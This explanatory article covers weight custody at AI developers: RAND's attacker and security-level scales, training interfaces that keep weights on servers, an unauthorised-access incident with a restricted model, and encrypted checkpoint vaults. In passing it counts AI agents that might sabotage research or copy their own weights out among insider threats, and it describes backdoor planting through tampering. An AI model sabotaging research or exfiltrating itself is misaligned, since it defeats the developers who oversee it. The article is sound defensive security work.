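# Restricting Developer Access to Model Weights: Checkpoint Storage, Approved Training Runs and Custody

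## What model weights are and who might take them

Restricting developer access to model weights is a security practice that lets an AI company's researchers build, test and study a model without having the files that contain it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run and alter the model. At most AI companies, many researchers have direct access to weights, meaning they can run their own code on machines that hold the weights in readable form. Under restricted access, the files would stay in controlled storage, only approved code could use them, and few people or systems could authorise their release.

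### How training produces a file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions useless. In pre-training, a program runs the model over a very large amount of text, measures how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error and η a small step size, each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, and the program repeats this step until it has worked through the data. People choose the data, the measure of error and the step size, but they rarely need to look at the weights themselves, which is a large part of why custody is practical.

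Fine-tuning continues the training procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. Post-training usually costs much less than pre-training, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can still bring large jumps in capability. Inference is the use of the finished model, which produces text one token at a time while its weights stay fixed.

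Long training runs get interrupted, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, often with the extra data needed to resume. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Common training methods keep at least two more numbers for every weight, so a resumable checkpoint may be several times larger. A single run can leave dozens of checkpoints, and a thief needs only one good one. Most are stored in data centres, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, told an audience of policymakers and researchers that some companies' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

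### What a copy gives its holder

Customers normally use a leading model through an online service. The company runs the model on its own machines, so it can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. These controls are not part of the weights file, so a thief who runs a stolen copy avoids them. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse, are in the weights, but Thiergart points out that a thief can remove them. The company cannot patch the stolen copy, switch it off or see what it is doing.

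Stealing a model's weights also spares a thief the cost of training it, and running it is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the sum spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These are old figures for old models, but they illustrate the gap between training and running costs. To run the stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers), which RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal.

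By 2024, RAND had counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Some developers publish weights on purpose and accept the same loss of control. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, describes such models as "beyond any developer's control". Guarding the original is pointless once the weights are public, so custody concerns only models that their developers mean to keep closed.

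Training methods, like weights, are worth stealing. A method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and whoever steals it can apply it to successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some such methods more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. But a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". Weights are also easier to guard, because a two-terabyte file is too large to memorise and, as RAND observed, most work with a model does not require free read access to all of its weights.

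### Theft, alteration and unrecorded use

Custody has three aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for the others. The most familiar aim is to stop theft, or exfiltration, which is the movement of weights out of the systems authorised to hold them.

Custody should also prevent secret changes to the weights. Without removing any files, someone who can write to a checkpoint or slip examples into the training data could degrade the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Thiergart argues that this danger grows as rivals' models become equally good. A country with an equally good model gains little by stealing a competitor's, but it could gain a great deal by sabotaging it, especially once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The damage might be gradual and hard to detect, and Thiergart says it is unknown how long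 a sabotaged developer would need to recover.

The remaining aim is to prevent unrecorded training or use. An intruder, an employee or an AI agent might fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, or run a powerful model, entirely on the company's own machines and without any log entry.

A limit on outgoing data makes weights harder to steal but does not prevent tampering. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from the whole file, can reveal that a checkpoint has been altered, though not that it has been copied. RAND's 2024 study covered theft, copying and mimicry, but not integrity. Several of its measures also help against tampering, including logs of every sensitive interaction and a rule against using a model in ways that bypass monitoring. However, a good score on RAND's scale does not by itself show that nobody has tampered with a model.

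### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and combined their judgements with published accounts of real attacks. The result was a list of 38 routes by which someone might reach a model's weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- defeating the access-control system
- going around the main defences, for instance to a less protected copy
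- attacks peculiar to AI systems
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- physical entry
- compromised suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job applicants

The number of routes matters because they are largely independent. Strong passwords, for example, do not prevent an attacker from bribing an employee.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), and five security levels to match.

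| Attacker | Rough effort behind one operation | Examples | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups on a low-priority job | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
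| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The budget grows a millionfold from the top row to the bottom. Even so, RAND judged that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

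To set the security levels, the experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. The levels are cumulative. SL2 requires weights to be kept on servers rather than laptops. SL3 adds a restrictive software interface between staff and weights and requires two independent layers of security, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

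RAND defines SL5 less confidently than the lower security levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while for SL5 that claim need only be plausible, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The scale is based on informed opinion because states do not publish their successes, and a count of known breaches would understate what they can do. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered its benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

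They have nonetheless become the common standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in 2026 and built a parallel scale for research secrets. In late 2026, reviewers used the original scale to place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objects that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems.

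The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard adopts RAND's strongest attacker, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as an operation comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, spending years and up to $1 billion on the task with the support of state infrastructure. They chiefly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more used internally than sold to customers. A hostile state would then have strong reasons to take the model or deny it to a rival, so the standard covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It reserves its strictest rules for "covered models", which are those a developer has judged capable enough to need them.

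### When an attacker has a researcher's account

Keeping outsiders out and trusting staff is not enough to meet these threats, because a computer can check a user's credentials but not their intentions. If a researcher's account can run any code on a machine with readable weights, so can anyone who controls that account. Even an honest, careful researcher may never learn that someone else has used it.

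An attacker can get into that position by deceiving, bribing or threatening an employee, by compromising a laptop, or by getting hired. In 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). AI agents are another kind of insider. An agent that works with a researcher's permissions can access whatever the researcher can, and Thiergart and colleagues count models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out among the insider threats.

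The more accounts have direct access to the weights, the more likely it is that at least one will be compromised. Suppose each account has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 99 per cent with 500 accounts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and about 18 per cent with 20. The 1 per cent is invented, and real takeovers are not independent, but no plausible correction would make 500 accounts as safe as 20. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 it treats disloyal employees and impostors together, because giving fewer people access and using interfaces that resist copying reduces the risk from both.

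Custody aims to ensure that nobody can obtain model weights through an ordinary researcher's account. The first step is to withhold the weights. Researchers would send their data and instructions to a training interface, a service that trains or queries the model on its own machines and returns results. The weights still have to be kept somewhere between jobs, so the second step is to store every checkpoint in an encrypted vault that releases it only under set rules. Training requires opening the vault, and a harmful job can look much like a useful one, so the third step is to approve each run. Someone authorises its code, data and purpose before it may use protected weights, and the hardware supplies proof of what it actually ran. Because reviewers will miss things, the fourth step is to place a physical limit on how much data per second can leave the machines that hold weights. Even a successful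 intruder would then need a long time to remove a file of several terabytes. The last step is to hold accountable the people who can change the rules or grant exceptions, by dividing that power among a few custodians, recording every copy and every use, and letting someone other than the custodians check the records.

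## Letting researchers train models without holding the weights

To fine-tune a model, a researcher usually writes a script that has direct access to the weights. The script can also save a copy of the weights or generate text that no central log records. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, contains an "informed guess" that 90 per cent of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers work this way. Redwood offers no data for the figure, so it is best read as an outsider's impression that direct access is the norm.

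Redwood thinks that under this arrangement most researchers could fairly easily misuse the weights, and a determined and inventive one could plausibly steal them. Researchers could also learn the model's architecture. Redwood considers that a smaller loss, because new architectures account for only a minority of the progress in methods since the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

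### How a training interface works

Companies have sold fine-tuning for years without handing over weights. In OpenAI's earlier services, a customer uploaded examples and OpenAI trained the model on them using its own algorithm. This works for customers who want that algorithm, but not for the many researchers at AI companies whose job is to invent new ones.

Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, splits training into smaller operations that a researcher can combine freely. The researcher writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer. The loop requests each operation from Thinking Machines' servers, which hold the weights and do the heavy computation. Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement.

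According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service trains models only by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. Suppose one of these, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (8,192 rows by 32 columns) and A (32 rows by 8,192 columns), to W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W, and training changes only A and B, which together hold 524,288 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. The 32 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more numbers.

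A researcher begins by naming a model and a rank, and the server creates an adapter. After that, four functions do most of the work:

- `forward_backward` takes a batch of inputs and a loss function, which is a formula for how bad the model's outputs are. The server runs the inputs through the model, calculates how a small change in each of the adapter's numbers would alter the loss, and keeps the results, called gradients.
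- `optim_step` uses the stored gradients to update the adapter.
- `sample` generates text from the model with its adapter.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint on the server.

Redwood judges that these operations are enough to build most commonly used training algorithms, from imitating examples to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

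### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a researcher wants to improve a model's arithmetic and asks it for 17 × 24 four times. One answer is right (408) and three are wrong. The researcher's program scores the right answer 1 and the others 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score. The results, called advantages, are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

| Step | What the researcher sends | What the server does | What comes back |
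|---|---|---|---|
| Create the adapter | A model's name and a rank | Sets up the adapter | A reference to it |
| Sample | The question, as tokens | Generates four answers | The answers and the probability of each token |
| Score | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the researcher's machine does the marking |
| `forward_backward` | The answers, their advantages and the name of a loss function | Computes gradients and keeps them | The loss |
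| `optim_step` | A step size | Updates the adapter | A confirmation |
| Save and repeat | A request to sample from the updated model | Stores the new adapter and loads it for sampling | A reference to it |

The training program retrain, which can use Tinker for its computation, divides the work in the same way. It keeps the dataset and scoring on the user's machine, while Tinker handles sampling, updates and checkpoints.

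For the fourth step, a simple loss function is L = −Σ Aᵢℓᵢ, where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. Reducing L makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Tinker has common loss functions built in, and the researcher picks one by name.

A researcher who has invented a new formula needs an extra exchange, which Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* sets out. The server first runs the model and returns the log-probabilities ℓᵢ. The researcher's machine calculates the loss from them, along with how much the loss would change with each one, ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, and sends those numbers back. The server then completes the calculation for the adapter's numbers, θ, by the chain rule:

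∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ)(∂ℓᵢ/∂θ)

In the arithmetic example, the researcher would send back −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, though a real run has one number for each token rather than each answer. The resulting gradient is exactly the one a script with direct access would have computed. The weights stay on the server, and the formula stays on the researcher's machine. The extra pass through the model increases computation by half, and the step can take up to three times as long.

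Thinking Machines' customers benefit because the server never receives their loss function, but an employer might see this as a drawback. A company would learn little from a stream of gradients about what its staff are training models to do, so an internal version of the interface would probably have to record the loss function as well.

Very little data needs to leave the server. The log-probabilities for a million tokens, at four bytes each, take up four megabytes, while a two-terabyte weights file is 500,000 times as large. Tinker also lets customers download their finished adapters. A developer protecting its own model would want to remove that option because the shapes of an adapter's matrices reveal part of the model's architecture, even though the adapter is of little use without the model.

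### What is on offer in late 2026

Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025. By October 2026, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), it offered models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters (weights). The company had also added controls that a custody scheme would need. Customers can divide work into members-only projects, limit each user's permissions by role, and retrieve an audit log.

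Most of the models on Tinker have published weights, so the service doesn't need to keep them private during training. A better test of training without access to the weights came on 5 November 2026 with Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines' own model of 594 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune the model while its weights were still closed. They could not download their checkpoints until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week after outside safety tests.

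Thinking Machines describes Tinker as "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally" (an API is an interface through which programs make requests). If that is true, the leading developers already have much of the necessary software. Redwood also came to believe that many employees of AI companies had known of such designs before it did. But a company can run an interface for convenience and still let researchers log in to the machines behind it. The interface improves security only if the company removes that direct access, and Thinking Machines' description is not evidence that any developer has done so.

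Other companies have adopted the same design. Fireworks AI runs a custom loss function on the user's machine and the model on its own machines. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server that accepts the same kinds of request and can train either an adapter or a model's full weights, so the interface does not depend on LoRA.

Amazon offers customers less freedom. *Restricted Model Packages*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a reinforcement learning service in which the customer supplies prompts and an environment for the model to act in, and Amazon runs the whole training job. The trained model goes into a "restricted package" in storage that Amazon manages. The customer can control who uses the package and can evaluate the model, but cannot download, export or view it. In September 2026 customers could not yet use a package as the starting point for more training, though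 Amazon had planned to add this feature in the third quarter of that year.

A developer might use both designs. Staff who apply a known method to new data would lose little under Amazon's design, and every job would follow a procedure the company had already checked. Staff who work on the algorithms themselves would need something closer to Tinker.

All these services protect a provider's weights from its customers. If a developer used one internally, the engineers who maintain the servers would still have direct access to the weights, and an intruder might attack the servers themselves. Redwood expects that defending the servers would be "wildly easier" than stopping misuse by everyone who can now read the weights. That seems right, because a server that accepts only a few types of request has far fewer features an attacker could exploit than a machine that runs any script. However, the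 few engineers who still had access would become more attractive targets.

### Which research needs the weights

Redwood argues that most research at a frontier company could go ahead without direct access to dangerous weights. It suggests counting a model as dangerous if it is more capable than any model available in October 2025, as the leading models of late 2026 are.

The work easiest to do through a training interface includes most research on reinforcement-learning algorithms, the creation of new tasks and environments, and studies of how training affects a model's personality. In each case, the researcher changes the data, scoring or loss function and observes how the model's behaviour changes. People who only need to run a model, such as those who design tests for it, can use an ordinary inference service. Redwood reports that researchers are glad to use a central service because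 they don't have to run the model themselves.

Some other researchers need closer access to a model, but the model doesn't have to be a dangerous one. Performance engineers, who make training and inference faster, can usually work with an early checkpoint, because speed depends mostly on the sizes of the matrices, which training doesn't change. People who study pre-training or new optimisers (the rules for updating weights) mostly experiment on small models. Redwood is less sure about quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the weights themselves, so researchers may have to use the final version.

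Pre-training is harder to fit into this scheme than Redwood's account implies, because although small experiments don't need protected weights, someone eventually has to run the large job that produces them. The last checkpoints of that run need as much protection as the finished model. Redwood remarks that a model fresh from pre-training may not be very dangerous if most of its later abilities come from reinforcement learning. That may be true of the model as it stands, but a thief would already have the result of the most expensive part of training, and a capable group could do the cheaper post-training itself.

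Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the main field that Redwood thinks needs detailed access to frontier weights. Researchers in the field examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token, and often alter them to see what changes. An interface could return activations, but a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes of them for every token. A study of a million tokens would generate 1.3 terabytes, nearly as much as a large model's weights. It would make more sense to analyse the activations on the server and send out only the results, but then the researcher's code would have to run where the weights are held. A company could insist on reviewing and signing that code first.

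Interpretability research also matters for safety. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, July 2026) says that researchers who could study open weights directly showed how shallow a model's trained refusals are. The company wants vetted safety researchers to have this kind of access to models it has not yet released. A custody scheme that shut interpretability researchers out would make the weights safer, but the developer would know less about its own model.

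### Would it help if one in ten kept access?

Redwood expects some researchers to still have direct access to the weights. It argues that the change would be a big win "even if 10% of your researchers needed to have direct model weight access", because the company could focus on those researchers.

In the earlier example of 500 accounts, each with an invented 1 per cent risk of compromise per year, the gain would come from reducing the number of accounts. If the company cuts it to 50, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year falls from about 99 per cent to about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the expected number of compromised accounts falls from five a year to one every two years. Even so, no security team would be content with a 39 per cent annual risk of losing a covered model.

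Suppose the company also gives the 50 remaining users stricter vetting, dedicated computers and close monitoring, which cuts each account's risk to 0.2 per cent. The overall chance drops to about 10 per cent. Taking the same precautions for all 500 users would leave it at 63 per cent and cost far more. Limiting the number of users and adding precautions for each one reduce the risk much more together than either does alone, which supports Redwood's point about attention.

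The example overstates the policy's benefit because it treats the 50 as a random sample of the 500. In reality they would include the people who run the training systems and those who study the most capable models. An attacker who learned that only 50 people could reach the weights would concentrate on them. The number also has to stay low. If managers grant an exception whenever an experiment runs late, 10 per cent can gradually rise back towards 90. Even so, a company can know each of 50 people and question any unusual use of their accounts, which is hardly possible with 500.

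### Delay and lost flexibility

Training through an interface means sending requests over a network and waiting for replies. Redwood did not know whether this is less efficient overall than a direct script. It thought the delays might matter more as AI systems take over research and put more effort into saving computation.

Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes how Tinker trains many customers' adapters together on groups of machines, in repeated rounds called clock cycles. If a program requests gradients and waits for the reply before requesting the update, the reply arrives just after the next cycle has begun. The update then has to wait for the following cycle, so a single training step takes three cycles. The usual remedy is to send both requests at once, which reduces the step to one cycle. Nous Research, an AI developer, cut the average time per step below that of Tinker's standard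 program by generating new answers while the server trained on earlier ones. Both programs ran on Tinker, so the comparison shows that a well-designed loop saves time, but not how Tinker compares with direct access to the weights.

Sharing machines can also reduce the cost of the interface. Because LoRA doesn't change the original weights, one copy of a model can serve many adapters, and one researcher's job can use machines that would otherwise sit idle while another researcher's program prepares its next request. Training the full weights loses this advantage because every experiment needs its own copy of the model. A developer would also have its servers and researchers on the same internal network, where messages travel faster than they do between Tinker and its customers. The remaining delay would still matter to a company racing its competitors.

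LoRA limits what researchers can do. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, summarised Thinking Machines' own experiments as showing that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small datasets and works extremely well for reinforcement learning, but is not a substitute for pre-training. An adapter can make only a limited change to the model, and a large dataset may require a bigger one. A company could support full-weight training through the same interface, as Together AI does, but it would give up the savings from sharing.

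Some experiments do not fit even then. In February 2026 Netflix described post-training software it had built for its own staff. It wrote that Tinker worked well for standard chat models, but that the structure of such tools "can limit deeper experimentation". Netflix wanted to change the final layer of its models and, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling LLM Post-Training at Netflix* (2026), to add tokens that stand for items in its catalogue. It also trains models from scratch on records of what its customers do.

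Staff at a frontier developer have less need to change a model's architecture, because most of them work on one family of language models whose architecture is already settled. Those who want to change it can often start with a small model. Redwood thinks Tinker is flexible enough that researchers would choose it even if they could have the weights. However, Netflix could build something else when the tool did not suit it, but a researcher under a custody rule could not. A good idea that the interface did not support might have to wait until an engineer added a function to support it.

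### When someone steals access to the interface

Someone with a valid account could still train harmful behaviour into a model through ordinary requests to a training interface, and Redwood considers it unclear whether a company can reliably prevent or detect this. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning access allows worse misuse than inference alone, but points out that the provider can still monitor use, keep safeguards in place and withdraw access. The altered model also stays on the company's machines, where staff can test and delete it.

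In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely guarded models of the time. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Only selected organisations could use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, describes the programme as relying on partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls".

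On the day of the announcement, several members of a private online forum began using the model. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026, citing Bloomberg). They used Mythos regularly from then on, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg published the story two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

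The group gained access to a model but, as far as these reports show, not to its weights. Anthropic could therefore close the accounts and examine its logs, which would not have helped against a stolen copy. But the outsiders apparently had about two weeks with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and the public learned of it from a journalist. If they had wanted to attack something, not having the weights would not have stopped them. They could have done more if the contractor's account had allowed them to train the model as well as query it.

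## Storing checkpoints under encryption and controlled keys

Anthropic could cut off the forum members because they used the model through an account and had no copy of the weights. A developer can cut off access this way only while it knows where every copy of the weights is and controls what can open each one. The vault is meant to ensure both, and it relies on encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it.

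RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and using hardware-based encryption for stored weights. A developer that does this mainly has to guard a 32-byte key rather than a two-terabyte file. The key is easier to lock away than the file but also much easier to copy, so most of the work of designing a secure storage system goes into handling keys.

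A company could set up and run its vault like this:

1. List every copy of the model's weights, including backups and converted versions.
2. Delete the copies that nobody needs.
3. Encrypt each remaining checkpoint under its own key.
4. Encrypt those keys under a master key, and keep the master key in tamper-resistant hardware.
5. Release a checkpoint's key only to a machine that proves what software it is running.
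6. Log each release and make it expire.

Listing and deleting come before encryption because encryption does nothing for a copy that nobody has recorded.

### How many checkpoints to keep

A trillion-parameter model's weights fill 2 TB at two bytes each, but a complete checkpoint also includes the data required to resume training. With Adam, a common optimiser, this means three more four-byte numbers for each weight: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its recent gradients, and a running average of their squares. A complete checkpoint therefore takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB. A developer that saved one every hour for 60 days would accumulate 60 × 24 × 14 TB = 20,160 TB, or about 20 petabytes.

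Few of these checkpoints stay useful for long. Hourly saves limit the loss from a crash to at most an hour of work, but after a day or two nobody would restart from most of the old files. The best reason to keep some of them is the risk of tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, lists returning to a known-safe checkpoint as a possible response to a security incident. If someone slips poisoned examples into the training data on day 20 and the company finds out on day 50, every checkpoint from the last 30 days is suspect, and the company needs one from before day 20. Researchers who study how a model's abilities develop also want old checkpoints, though they can usually do without the data needed to resume training.

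A company might therefore keep complete checkpoints for two days, one complete checkpoint a week, and a daily copy of the weights alone:

| What the company keeps | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly checkpoint for 60 days | 1,440 | 14 TB | 20,160 TB |
| Shorter schedule: complete checkpoints from the last 48 hours | 48 | 14 TB | 672 TB |
| Shorter schedule: one complete checkpoint a week | 8 | 14 TB | 112 TB |
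| Shorter schedule: the two-byte weights once a day | 60 | 2 TB | 120 TB |
| Total for the shorter schedule | 116 | | 904 TB |

The shorter schedule needs less than 5 per cent of the storage. It reduces the risk of theft by much less, because the company has to keep the newest checkpoints, which are usually the ones most worth stealing. Its main benefit is that staff can keep track of 116 checkpoints more easily than 1,440 and are more likely to notice one in the wrong place.

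Storing the weights apart from the resumption data also reduces exposure. A job that tests a model needs only the 2 TB of weights, so its machine should not receive a key to anything else. The company has to separate the data by what someone could learn from it, even if the training software groups the files differently. The four-byte copies are more precise copies of the weights, so a resumption file that includes them is as dangerous as the model. The rest of the resumption data is 8 TB of running averages, which are not enough to run the model. They still need encryption because they would help someone who also had the weights to continue training, but the company could keep them in cheaper storage under looser rules.

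### One key for each checkpoint

For each checkpoint, the vault's software generates a random key, K, and encrypts the files with it. It then wraps K, meaning it encrypts K under the master key, M, and stores the wrapped key next to the files. M stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and never releases its keys in readable form. To open a checkpoint, the software passes the wrapped key to the module, which decrypts K and re-encrypts it for the machine that has permission to use it.

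Each checkpoint has its own key, so a leaked K exposes only that checkpoint, not the other 115. Wrapping also makes the master key quick to replace. The 116 keys take up less than four kilobytes, so the module can rewrap them under a new master key in moments, whereas re-encrypting 904 TB at ten gigabytes a second would take about 25 hours. Replacing the master key does not help if K itself has leaked. The company then has to re-encrypt that checkpoint under a new key, and anyone who has K and a copy of the old encrypted files can still read them.

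Giving each checkpoint its own key also lets a company delete checkpoints that it cannot find. If it destroys a checkpoint's key, every encrypted copy of that checkpoint becomes useless, including copies in forgotten backups. However, those backups may also contain a wrapped copy of the key, which the master key can still unwrap. A more thorough method is to create a new master key, use it to wrap only the keys the company still needs, and then destroy the old master key and every backup of it.

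A module certified under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is not necessarily safe from a powerful state. Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard was not explicitly designed with such attackers in mind.

### Splitting the master key among five people

The company needs a backup of M, because it would lose every checkpoint if M existed in only one module and that module failed. But anyone who opened a safe containing a complete copy could decrypt every checkpoint. The usual solution is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The company divides M among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

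Suppose the company wants any three of five people to be able to recover the key. Real keys are enormous numbers, but let this one be 42, and do all the arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The module picks two more numbers at random, say 17 and 5, and forms a curve that meets the vertical axis at the key:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101)

It gives the first holder f(1) = 64, the second f(2) = 96, and the others 37, 89 and 50. It then erases the two random numbers. Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out where it meets the axis. For the first three holders, the formula is:

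f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 37 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101

Two holders together cannot narrow down the key. For each of the 101 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through that key and their two points, so every key remains as likely as before.

Requiring three of the five holders balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 100,000. If each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a share, the chance of losing at least three, and with them the key, is about 0.1 per cent. Requiring all five holders would make theft even harder, but would leave the company with a 23 per cent chance each year of being unable to rebuild the key. These percentages, like those for the researchers' accounts, are invented, and the risks are not really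 independent. A state that wanted the key would go after several holders at once, and one office fire could destroy several shares, so the company should keep the shares in different places.

The machine that combines the shares holds the whole master key at that moment, so the holders should enter their shares directly into a replacement module, not into an ordinary computer. Companies can also use split keys for everyday approvals. Thiergart and colleagues name them as one way to enforce dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive action.

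### Releasing a key to a machine that proves what it is running

Before the vault releases a key, it should check the machine as well as the person asking. It can do this through attestation, in which hardware provides signed proof of its identity and the software it is running. When an AI accelerator (a chip, usually a GPU, that does most of a model's computation) starts up, it can take a fingerprint of its built-in software and sign the result with a key that only the hardware can use. Thiergart and colleagues would require this of every accelerator in a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines that are the only ones allowed to process a covered model's weights. The vault can check the signature without trusting the host, the computer the accelerator is attached to.

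The company also has to write down which machines and programs may have the key. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, published an open format for such rules called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a closed model on their own machines. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract's terms.

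Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies a set of weights, the fingerprints of the software that may open them, and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. Both the developer and a custodian, who runs the service that releases keys, sign it. A release then has four steps:

1. A machine asks for the key, and the release service sends it a random challenge that works only once.
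2. The machine returns signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the software it is running, and a temporary public key created for this launch. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
3. The service checks the signatures and certificates, confirms that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked the hardware's credentials, and looks for the fingerprint in the manifest.
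4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only this launch of the software can read it.

The challenge prevents a machine from reusing old evidence. Forwarding another machine's evidence also fails, because the machine that forwards it cannot read the key the service returns. The service must also be configured in advance to follow a specific manifest, since a requester could otherwise supply its own policy with valid signatures.

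Permission under the manifest expires unless the machine renews it. If a renewal fails, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique warns that a program can record that it has wiped a key when the key is still in memory, so each company has to build and test its own key wiping. A developer's vault would also log each request, including the checkpoint, the person asking, the software's fingerprint and the time the permission ends.

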